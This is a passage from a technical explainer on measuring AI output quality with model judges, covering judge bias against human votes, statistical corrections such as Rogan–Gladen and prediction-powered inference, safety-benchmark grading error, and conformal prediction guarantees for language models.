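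The other three judges show that a judge won't always rank systems this well. With only nine systems, τ is too coarse to show whether a judge's errors are random or biased. Han and Kim found clear biases by comparing the judges' scores with the votes for each company's systems. Luna scored Anthropic's systems 24.5 percentage points higher than the voters did. A shift of that size would turn a 70% win rate against an Anthropic system into a loss. All five judges underrated Mistral's and Alibaba's systems.

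The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Their verdicts were not necessarily worse, since voters may give more weight to presentation and stronger models more to correctness. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may partly explain its poor result.

### What a second judge adds

People without human labels often check a judge's conclusion with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On average, one judge's conclusion was right 80% of the time, and a conclusion that two judges shared was right 90% of the time.

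All of that gain came from Luna. When Han and Kim required Haiku or Flash-Lite to confirm Luna's conclusions, seven of the eight that survived were right, compared with seven of 14 before. But this left a conclusion for only eight of the 23 pairings. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree with each other didn't improve accuracy, because both were wrong about the same pairing. Someone who sees two judges agree can't tell which of these situations applies. A majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78, lower than that of the best single judges.

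More verdicts from the same judge didn't solve the problem either. Even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts, Opus failed to find the voters' favourite reliably in eight pairings and Luna in 16. In many of those pairings the judge leaned towards the wrong system, so a larger sample would only have confirmed the mistake. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to find the favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairings, while the human votes needed 50 or more in eight of them, so these two judges were less noisy than single voters.

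The judges also tended to disagree with the voter on the same battles. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all chose a winner in 2,351 battles, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been only 3.5%.

The same difficulty arises with a larger panel. Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, had twelve models judge 1,460 English battles for its *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026). Han and Kim report that even when all twelve models chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

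It is tempting to conclude that the judges share a serious bias, but one vote from one user is a noisy standard. If 15% of voters picked the answer that most readers would consider worse, three perfect judges would all disagree with the voter in 15% of battles. The formula for the reported win rate has a counterpart here. If the panel picks the answer that most readers would prefer with probability a, voters do so with probability v, and their errors are independent, then

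share of matching verdicts − ½ = 2(a − ½)(v − ½)

If voters are right 80% of the time (v = 80%), a match rate of 60.6% implies that the unanimous panel was right about 68% of the time. If v is 60.6%, the panel was always right. Unanimous battles are probably clearer than most, so it seems unlikely that voters would be that unreliable on them, unless they care about something the judges ignore. Estimating v would require several votes on each battle.

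This kind of noise mostly averages out over 100 or more votes on a pair of systems, so the human ranking is a fairly good standard for the judge's ranking. On single battles, though, it makes every judge look worse than it is. A low κ against single votes is therefore a reason not to trust a judge yet, but not proof that its verdicts are bad.

Arena also found that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Part of this preference may be poor judgment. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with a baseline that allowed for their general quality, and only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference stayed statistically significant. Bias towards other companies' systems can matter just as much. In Han and Kim's data, Haiku underrated Anthropic's systems, and the largest company bias was Luna's in favour of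 a competitor.

### More favourable results

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) got better results with rankings in *JuStRank*. They tested 48 judges on 63 systems that had each answered 500 prompts. Forty of the judges came from giving ten language models four kinds of instructions each, and the other eight were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. The best judge's ranking had a τ of 0.83 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, so it reversed about one pair of systems in twelve. Some reward models with only 8 billion parameters did about as well as much larger language models.

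The range of systems probably explains part of the difference between 0.83 and Han and Kim's median of 0.67. A list of 63 systems includes many pairs of obviously unequal quality, which are the easy comparisons that Deutsch and colleagues warned about. The choice of instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, and 0.83 is the result for the best combination of the two.

Gera and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards a system as the average, over all its opponents, of

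judge's win rate − human win rate

Judges with more uneven biases tended to rank systems less well (a correlation of −0.56). Most of the judges shared several biases. Many ranked Athene-70B first, and the judges' median rank for GPT-4-0613 was 38th, compared with 27th in the human ranking. Replacing one judge with another would often not have corrected these errors.

Some judges also exaggerated the gap between strong and weak systems, whereas random errors would shrink it. When people preferred a system 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This makes it easier to rank systems from a few prompts, but the judge's 90% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of users who would prefer the system.

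The best evidence for using a judge on single outputs comes from the narrower task of grading answers against a known correct answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three trained annotators graded the same 1,994 answers as right, partly right or wrong. The annotators' average κ with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, or slightly better.

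To explain why they didn't rely on correlation alone, Han and colleagues also describe a judge that consistently marks answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human grades could be 0.95, while its κ would be only 0.45. Such a judge could rank answers well, but applying a fixed pass mark to its grades would reject many good answers.

This result doesn't conflict with the low κ in Chatbot Arena battles, because checking an answer against a reference is easier than guessing which of two answers a stranger will like. It also doesn't hold equally well for every kind of question. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on 200 technical questions from the same benchmark. The best judge reached a κ of 0.62, compared with a human κ of only 0.56, so it was as good as the human labels could show. On another dataset,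 PandaLM, the best judge had a higher κ, 0.75, but still had plenty of room to improve because people reached 0.92.

### A procedure for item-level use

Bavaresco (2025) recommends testing a judge against human annotations for the particular task before using it. The following is one way to test a judge that will make decisions about single outputs.

1. Decide what the judge is for and which mistakes matter. A judge that picks the better of two drafts only has to compare answers to the same prompt. One that blocks answers has to apply the same standard to every prompt. Set the pass mark before seeing any results.
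2. Collect outputs from the system and the kinds of prompt that the judge will face, including enough bad ones. If 2% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20. A judge that catches 18 of those could have a true catch rate anywhere from 70% to 97%. If it catches 90 out of 100, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%. Taking extra outputs from risky topics is a cheap way to find more bad ones, as long as someone records how many came from where.
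3. Have at least three qualified people grade each output without seeing the judge's verdict. Compare the judge with each of them, and compare them with each other. If the people often disagree, the instructions may need work before anyone can test a judge.
4. Run the judge with the same prompt and settings as in actual use. For comparisons, try both orders. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers. Keep the raw replies too. In the same researchers' experiment with debating judges, the software counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. They had not saved the replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the debate.
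5. Report missed bad outputs and false alarms separately. At an error rate of 2%, a judge that approves everything is 98% accurate. One that is right about 90% of bad outputs and 90% of good ones sounds better, but out of 10,000 outputs it would flag 180 bad ones and 980 good ones, a positive predictive value of about 16%.
6. Break the results down by topic, language, length and the system that wrote the output, since an overall figure can hide a weak spot such as drug doses.
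7. Repeat the test whenever the judge, its instructions or the system changes. A newer judge isn't necessarily a better one. Yang and colleagues found no reliable improvement from one MiniMax release to the next across four releases, and no judge was best on all four of their datasets.

A judge that fails this test may still be good enough to rank systems, or to estimate an error rate once someone has corrected for its mistakes. Disagreement within a panel of judges may help decide which outputs a person should check.

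## Estimating a population rate from imperfect verdicts

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, we can correct the failure rate it reports without knowing which verdicts were wrong. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

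### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a share t of a model's outputs is bad. The judge flags a share s of the bad outputs and wrongly flags a share u of the good ones. The total share that it flags is then

f = t·s + (1 − t)·u

Subtracting u from both sides gives f − u = t(s − u), so

t = (f − u) / (s − u)

If a judge flags 3% of outputs, catches 80% of bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, the true rate of bad outputs is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 outputs, about 128 are bad. The judge flags 300 outputs, of which 103 are bad and 197 are good. The correction gives the number of bad outputs, but it doesn't identify which 103 of the 300 flagged outputs are bad, or which of the unflagged outputs are the other 25 bad ones.

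The raw figure of 3% is more than twice the true rate. This judge's raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below about 9%, because false alarms then outnumber missed bad outputs, and too low when the true rate is above that.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate. A company that accepts at most 1% bad outputs would compare this judge's flag rate with 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.01, or 2.78%.

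### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

Nobody knows s and u exactly. Evaluators estimate them from outputs that people have labelled, and errors in these estimates carry over into the result. If the judge scores n outputs, and people have labelled m₁ bad outputs and m₀ good ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² · u(1 − u)/m₀ + t² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − u)²

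The table applies this to the example, with 10,000 judged outputs.

| Good outputs labelled | Bad outputs labelled | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| 500 | 100 | 0% to 2.9% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0% to 2.9% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.6% to 1.9% |

With 500 good outputs, the estimate of the false alarm rate is based on about 10 false alarms. The corrected failure rate would be 2.5% if the true false alarm rate were 1% instead of 2%, and zero if it were 3%. The catch rate hardly matters here because it affects so few outputs.

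Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. In this example, about 96% of the labels should go to good outputs. Because of the division by (s − u)², a judge that can barely tell good outputs from bad ones also gives a very wide range, however many outputs it scores.

It may be better to ignore the judge. If people labelled 600 randomly chosen outputs and counted the bad ones, the range would be about 0.4% to 2.2%, narrower than the range from 500 good and 100 bad outputs plus 10,000 verdicts. The correction is more useful when the labels already exist or can be reused for many measurements.

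### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average without estimating the two error rates. It has four steps.

1. The judge scores a large number of outputs, N, giving 1 to each bad output and 0 to each good one. Suppose it flags 3.0% of 10,000.
2. People label a separate random sample of n outputs from the same source, and the judge scores these too. Suppose that out of 1,000, people find 14 bad outputs and the judge flags 33.
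3. The average human label minus the average judge score in this sample is the correction term. Here it is 1.4% − 3.3%, or −1.9 percentage points.
4. Adding the correction term to the judge's average on the large set gives 3.0% − 1.9%, or 1.1%.

The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the sample has the same expected bias as the large set. Its variance is

Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n

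Judge scores are cheap, so N can be large enough to make the first term small. The second term is small if the judge's mistakes are rare compared with bad outputs. In this example they aren't, since the judge makes about 223 mistakes per 10,000 outputs and only 128 of those outputs are bad. Adding the judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, with a standard error of 0.50 percentage points instead of the 0.36 that the 1,000 human labels would give alone.

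The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the four-step estimate, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the judge flagged more of the labelled sample than of the large set, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many bad outputs. The estimate should therefore be a little below the human figure of 1.4%. The best weight here is about 0.31, which gives 1.3%. With the best weight, the variance is

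(Var(human)/n) × (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels on single outputs. In the example, ρ² is about 0.26. The judge reduces the variance by 24%, so the evaluator can reach the same precision with 24% fewer human labels.

### Savings in evaluating translation

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used this method to compare translation systems. For each source sentence, they calculated the difference between two systems' human scores and the difference between the same systems' automatic scores. The share of human annotation saved is about the square of the correlation between these differences, so with a correlation of 0.4 the method saves only about 16%.

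The best metric saved only about 19% of the annotation for translation from English to Chinese, 14% from English to Russian and 9% from Chinese to English. BLEU saved 0.3%, 1.4% and 0.5% for the same pairs. A metric that ranks systems well may still save very little, because the saving depends on how well it agrees with human scores on individual sentences. For English to Chinese, a BLEU variant called eBLEU had a correlation of 0.91 with human scores across systems but saved only 1.1%.

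The method is more valuable for guarding against false confidence. When Gao and colleagues relied only on GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, their 95% intervals contained the human result only about 30% of the time. With the human correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

That protection weakens when there are very few labels, partly because the evaluator must estimate the best weight from them. In simulations with 20 labels and no real difference, a standard test reported a difference up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the differences, stayed near 5%.

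### Why the newest models are hard to test cheaply

A better statistical method would not raise these savings much. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that with yes-or-no scores and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a lower variance than the weighted estimate. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the system's outputs are good. In that case, correction can save at most half of the human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

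Suppose a model fails on 1% of questions and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 1% of answers. In the best case, all the judge's mistakes are false alarms, so it flags 2% of answers, and half of those are failures. Its ρ² is then just under one half. If its mistakes are split evenly between false alarms and missed failures, ρ² falls to about a quarter.

Developers most need cheap evaluation for a new model that may be better than every available judge. Without correction, a weaker judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and two new models get those 80 right plus some of the other 20. Model A gets 5 more right, and model B gets 15 more. If the evaluator uses the judge's answers as the answer key, every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as an error. A scores 95 and B scores 85, although their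 true scores are 85 and 95. Human labels can correct the scores, but the developer still needs at least half as many labels as it would without a judge.

Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. Judges that gave yes-or-no scores saved more than half of the labels only when they were strong models evaluating the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead helped, but not enough to exceed the limit that applies when the evaluated model is as good as the judge.

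The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering, as it may be when the judge has a reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum share of labels it can save rises from one half to three quarters. But even when judging is easy, the judge may not be accurate enough for a very safe model. If a model gives one unsafe answer in 1,000, a judge must be wrong less than once in 1,000 verdicts to save more than half of the labels.

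### Evaluator error in a safety grade

A judge's mistakes can affect the published results of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, and a group of language models judges whether each answer breaks the rules. The share of violations determines the chatbot's grade (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). "Excellent" requires at most 0.1% violations. The other grades depend on the chatbot's violation rate divided by that of a reference system, which is based on two of the best small open models.

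| Grade | System's violation rate divided by the reference rate |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 0.5 or less |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

Ghosh and colleagues report that evaluator error was the largest source of error they observed. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe answers. They acknowledge that the resulting range of possible scores can span several grades. They argue that comparing a system with the reference system greatly reduces the problem, because the same evaluator judges both.

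Comparing a system with a reference system helps, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's error. Suppose, with invented figures, that the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers. If the reference system's true violation rate is 4% and a new system's is 1%, the true ratio is 0.25, and the new system should get "Very Good". But the evaluator flags 5.72% and 2.93% of their answers, a ratio of 0.51, so the new system gets "Good". False alarms add nearly the same amount to both rates, which pulls the ratio towards 1. This also makes bad systems look better than they are, so one with a true rate of 12.5% would get "Fair" when it should get "Poor".

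Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to both systems would solve this, and it would be simpler than usual. When one corrected rate is divided by the other, s − u cancels, leaving

(system's flag rate − u) / (reference flag rate − u)

Calculating the ratio requires only the false alarm rate. In the example, 0.93/3.72 gives the correct ratio of 0.25. "Excellent" would still be a problem because it depends on the system's own rate. With a false alarm rate of 2%, a system that never broke the rules would still appear to break them 2% of the time.

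### When the labelled sample differs from deployment

The two corrections fail in different ways when the labelled outputs differ from those the model produces in use. Suppose a developer labels outputs from an attack exercise, and half of them are bad. The judge from the first example flags 41% of them, so the correction term in prediction-powered inference is 50% − 41%, or +9 percentage points. Adding this to the 3% flagged in ordinary use gives 12%, about nine times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 1.3%, because it takes only the judge's two error rates from the labelled sample, and these don't depend on what share of the sample is bad. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

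The correction fails if the judge's error rates change between settings. Bad outputs in an attack exercise may be more obvious than those in ordinary use. If the judge catches only 40% of the subtler ones, a flag rate of 3% means a true rate of 2.6%, not 1.3%. If ordinary use includes more medical questions and the judge wrongly flags 3% of good answers instead of 2%, the same flag rate means a true rate of zero. The judge's verdicts alone can't distinguish these cases.

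A judge's error rates can also differ from one model to another. In Han and Kim's experiment, three of the five judges favoured systems from their own company. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than measuring one, because the same correction may not suit both. If two models each fail 1.3% of the time, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of one model's good answers and 3% of the other's, correcting both results with the 2% figure gives the second model an estimated failure rate of 2.6%.

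One response is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each kind of output, as a version of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does. This helps when the mix of topics changes, but it needs enough labels for every topic and can't correct for a kind of output that nobody has labelled. Labelling a fresh random sample from current use is safer, because prediction-powered inference then works even if the judge's error rates have changed.

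The corrected failure rate still depends on the accuracy of the human labels. For AILuminate, three raters labelled each sampled answer and the majority decided. MLCommons also commissioned a study in which psychiatric experts looked for unacceptable answers about suicide and self-harm that ordinary raters might miss. If the raters miss such answers, the corrected rate will omit them too.

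## What a guarantee on average says about one output

The corrections in the last section turn verdicts on single outputs into a failure rate for the whole model. Developers often want to use a known failure rate to infer something about a particular answer. Statisticians use the term *ecological fallacy* for the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of its members.

This mistake can even make an effect appear to run in the wrong direction. In the example from the first section, 30% of the answers about drug doses were wrong, but only about 0.5% of the others. Suppose the dose answers average 300 words and the others 100. Across the two topics, longer answers would seem riskier. But among the dose answers, the longer ones may be safer, because they mention kidney disease and other exceptions. If so, a filter that blocked the longest answers would remove the safest advice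 about doses.

### One output, many error rates

Every output also belongs to many groups with different error rates. The *reference class problem* is deciding which group to use. The table divides the 10,000 outputs from earlier sections into some invented subgroups.

| Group | Outputs | Bad outputs | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| Drug doses | 500 | 150 | 30% |
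| Drug doses for children | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Drug doses copied from an official leaflet | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Drug doses for children, copied from a leaflet | 2 | 0 | 0% |

An answer that gives a child's dose from a leaflet belongs to all five groups. The narrowest of the five resembles it most but has only two outputs, too few to estimate an error rate reliably. Even if half of such answers were bad, both would be fine a quarter of the time. The narrowest possible group contains only the answer itself. Its error rate is either 0% or 100%, but nobody knows which until someone checks the answer.

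### Split conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a way to get a guarantee from any model, good or bad, without choosing a reference class. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) describes a common version, split conformal prediction. In its example, a doctor predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. For a 95% guarantee, the steps are as follows.

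1. Train a model on some of the past patients.
2. Use it to predict the outcomes of the others, say 99 patients, and record how far off each prediction was.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th. In general, for n errors and an allowed failure rate α, take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Suppose it is 8 mmHg.
4. Add and subtract this number from the prediction for each new patient. If the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg, the doctor says "between 4 and 20".

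If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the error for this patient is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. So it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and if it is, the interval contains the true outcome. A bad model makes larger errors, so its intervals are wider, but the guarantee still holds. The method needs at least 19 patients in step 2. With 18, the formula requires the 19th smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to include every number.

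### Removing doubtful claims from a text

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this idea to text by deleting the claims most likely to be false. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that splits each answer into single claims and gives each claim an uncertainty score, which is compared with a cutoff. For example, the sentence "Paris is the capital of France and dates from the third century BC" contains two claims.

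1. Generate answers to N calibration prompts and label every claim as true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest uncertainty score among its false claims. Any cutoff below this number removes all the false claims.
3. Sort these N numbers from largest to smallest and use the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. In each new answer, delete every claim whose uncertainty score is above the cutoff.

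With 99 calibration prompts and a target of 80%, the cutoff is the 80th largest number. By the same ranking argument as before, a new answer has an 80% chance of containing no false claims after the deletions.

Meeting this guarantee can mean deleting most of the true claims. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested the method on answers about eight subjects, such as movies and landmarks. At a target of 80%, it deleted about 82% of the true claims that Mistral 7B made and 81% of those that Gemma-3 12B made, which left about four or five claims per answer. Only about 19% of Mistral's claims seem to have been false before filtering. The filter deletes so many true claims because the uncertainty scores do not separate them very well from false ones. An answer with no claims left also counts as a success.

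The guarantee also depends on the labels. Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the claims and checked 40 of its labels against human judgments. Most matched, and when they didn't, GPT-4o had usually marked a true claim as false. Another assumption is that an answer is right if each of its claims is right. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) also requires the remaining claims to be coherent. This matters in a mathematical argument, where deleting one step can leave later steps unsupported.

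### What the guarantee promises

Both methods give a *marginal guarantee*, which holds on average over all cases that may arrive. With a 95% target, if someone repeated the whole procedure many times, each time with a new calibration set and one new prompt, at least 95% of the results would be right. The guarantee does not mean that any particular prompt has a 95% chance of a right result.

Suppose a system handles 90% of prompts correctly 99% of the time and the other 10% only 59% of the time. Its average is

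0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59% = 95%

so it meets a 95% guarantee. If the difficult 10% are questions about rare diseases, people who ask about them get a wrong answer 41% of the time. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's intervals could even be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients.

The claim filter's results show the same problem on a smaller scale. With one cutoff for all eight subjects and a target of 80%, 87.7% of Gemma's answers about movies had no false claims, but only 65.1% of its answers about artworks did.

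The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, although a developer usually has only one. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, the true success rate for a particular set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. A larger calibration set reduces this variation but does not improve the success rate on the difficult 10% of prompts.

### Why no method can protect every case

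A *conditional guarantee* holds for each given case or each given group of cases. For the doctor, the strongest version would be

P(outcome is in the interval | patient has features x) ≥ 95%, for every x

Barber and colleagues discuss earlier proofs, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee that its intervals contain the true value at a chosen rate among patients with the same features. If features such as blood values vary continuously, any method that gives this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient.

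Past records contain nobody exactly like the new patient. If patients with exactly these blood values reacted completely differently from everyone else, the records would look the same. A method that must be right 95% of the time even in that case therefore cannot rule out any outcome. It could meet the guarantee by answering "any number" 95% of the time and giving an empty interval otherwise, but this would be useless to the doctor.

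Barber and colleagues then considered a more modest goal, a success rate of at least 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. An easy way to achieve this is to use a marginal guarantee of 99.5%. Failures then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if they all fall in one group that makes up 10% of patients, the failure rate in that group is at most 5%.

They proved that no method can do essentially better. Let α be the allowed failure rate, δ the size of the smallest protected group, and L(p) the shortest average interval that someone who knew the true distribution could use to be right with probability p. The expected length of the intervals is then at least the smallest value of

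(1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L(1 − cαδ), for c between 0 and 1

The factor c allows for tricks such as sometimes returning an empty interval. If the errors follow the same bell curve for every patient, these tricks don't help, and the bound is the length of a 99.5% interval. That is 43% longer than a 95% interval, and protecting groups as small as 1% of patients would raise the figure to 78%.

The main idea of the proof is that a method which protects every large enough group of patients must also protect groups defined by their outcomes. One such group is the 10% of patients whose outcomes were furthest from the prediction. If the population were replaced by a list of patients so long that a sample would almost never include the same person twice, the method would behave almost identically. No two patients on the list have exactly the same features, so the extreme 10% can be identified by their features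 alone. They therefore form a group like any other, and the intervals must be right for 95% of them. Because the intervals miss the most extreme outcomes first, the failures can be at most 5% of that 10%, or 0.5% of all patients.

These results apply to *distribution-free* methods, which make no assumptions about how outcomes depend on features. They don't assume that similar patients react similarly, for example, but they do assume that new patients come from the same source as the old ones. A method that assumes outcomes change smoothly with the features can get close to a conditional guarantee with enough data. That assumption may be reasonable for blood pressure, but it is riskier for text. A program may represent two prompts about drugs with similar names almost identically even if the correct doses are very different.

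The results also assume that exactly the same case rarely comes up twice. A system that repeatedly answers the same 50 questions can avoid the problem, because its developer can calibrate each question separately.

The theorem concerns intervals for numbers, but the easy solution also works for the claim filter. A developer who wants a 95% guarantee in every group that makes up at least 10% of prompts can calibrate the filter to 99.5%. This takes at least 199 labelled answers, because with fewer the filter would delete everything. A filter this strict would delete even more true claims than the one with an 80% target did.

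### Groups and features chosen in advance

Useful guarantees are possible if the developer decides in advance which groups to protect. The simplest method is to divide the cases into separate groups and calibrate each on its own. For a 95% guarantee, each group needs at least 19 labelled cases, and considerably more for reliable results.

Groups can also overlap. For each new patient, Barber and colleagues calculate an interval for every named group that includes the patient and use the widest. Similarly, a claim filter could give the answer with a child's dose from a leaflet the strictest cutoff among its groups. The developer then doesn't have to choose one reference class but still has to list the ones that matter, and a group left off the list gets no guarantee of its own.

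The number of calibration cases limits how varied the groups can be. Barber and colleagues measure variety by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that the groups can divide up in every possible way. With n calibration cases, their method gives nearly the shortest intervals possible for a method of its kind when the VC dimension is well below δn/log²(n). When the groups can divide almost every set of 2n + 2 cases in every possible way, no method beats the 99.5% solution. If each group consists of patients within some distance of a given point, and d measurements describe each patient, the VC dimension is d + 1, so describing patients in more detail requires more data.

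A developer can also choose features instead of groups. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, show that most guarantees of this kind limit a weighted failure rate:

E[f(X) · failure] / E[f(X)] ≤ α

Here f(X) is the weight given to a case with features X. Setting f to 1 for every case gives the ordinary marginal guarantee, and setting it to 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives a guarantee for that group. A method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès satisfies the inequality for every non-negative weighting that is a linear combination of features chosen in advance, such as a prompt's length and difficulty.

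Lee and Ren propose limiting the root mean square of the failure rates of many small neighbourhoods, which gives high failure rates more influence than an ordinary average does. In the earlier example, 90% of prompts have a failure rate of 1% and the rest have 41%. The average is 5%, but the root mean square is about 13%, so this system would exceed a 5% limit on the root mean square. Some neighbourhoods could still have very high failure rates under such a limit, but they would be rare. At most 1.5% of neighbourhoods could have a failure rate of 41% or more, compared with 12% if the 5% limit applied to the ordinary average.

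### Adaptive cutoffs for language models

Rubashevskii and colleagues tried to even out the claim filter's results without naming any groups. They trained a small network to predict, from a prompt's embedding, how strict the cutoff needed to be. They divided the uncertainty scores by this prediction and used a separate set of prompts to calibrate a single cutoff for the rescaled scores. The marginal guarantee holds even if the network's predictions are bad, but good predictions make the success rate more even across prompts.

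The table shows the share of Gemma's answers that contained no false claims, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. The target was 80%.

| Subject | One cutoff | Adaptive cutoff | Separate cutoff for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Average distance from 80%, all eight subjects | 6.45 points | 0.85 points | 0.50 points |

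For Mistral, the adaptive cutoff reduced the average distance from 3.60 to 0.87 points. It deleted about as many claims as before, but more from answers about artworks and fewer from answers about movies. It did almost as well as separate cutoffs, even though the network had no access to the subject labels.

These improvements are not guaranteed, however. Results for individual subjects also varied more across splits of the data than they did with one cutoff, and a developer who calibrates once gets only one split.

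Some methods instead return several candidate answers and guarantee that at least one is right. In *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, Ye, Pan and Li (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer each school mathematics problem five times and had a second model score the answers. Their method keeps the answers that pass a cutoff, which depends on how difficult the problem seems. The target was a 95% chance that the kept answers include a correct one.

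| Method | Problems with a correct answer kept | Same, in the worst of five difficulty groups | Answers kept per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked answer only | 96.4% | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| One cutoff | 95.1% | 79.9% | 4.73 |
| Adaptive cutoff, shortened lists | 94.8% | 88.5% | 2.35 |
| Adaptive cutoff, full lists and a safety margin | 95.2% | 88.8% | 4.59 |

The worst group's success rate was much higher with the adaptive cutoffs than with the single cutoff, but still more than 6 points below the target. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which covers smooth weightings of difficulty, not each of the five groups separately. Keeping only the top-ranked answer did nearly as well in the worst group and would have given a user just one answer to read.

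On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the version with shortened lists missed its 80% target even on average, reaching 76.2%, probably because the guarantee applies to the full lists. The version with full lists and a safety margin reached 80.1%. In the worse of two groups, its success rate was 76.3%, compared with 65.1% for a single cutoff.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

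A list of candidates can only contain answers that the model has produced. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, generated 50 answers to each question and combined those with the same meaning. The lists were meant to include the correct answer 90% of the time, but across 30 combinations of models and datasets, they included it only 65% of the time on average.

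On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, three small models had a correct answer among their 50 samples for between 21% and 37% of questions. Each model's result matched that share exactly, so no other cutoff could have done better. Using a larger model helped only a little. Across all the datasets, Qwen3-8B had a correct answer among its samples for 61% of questions, and Qwen3-32B for 66%.

Azizi also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would produce the correct answer. Among the questions it classified as answerable, the success rate was 74%. If the samples contain no correct answer for 20% of these questions, the success rate can't exceed 80%. A 90% guarantee is therefore possible only if the classifier is wrong about at most 10% of the questions it classifies as answerable.

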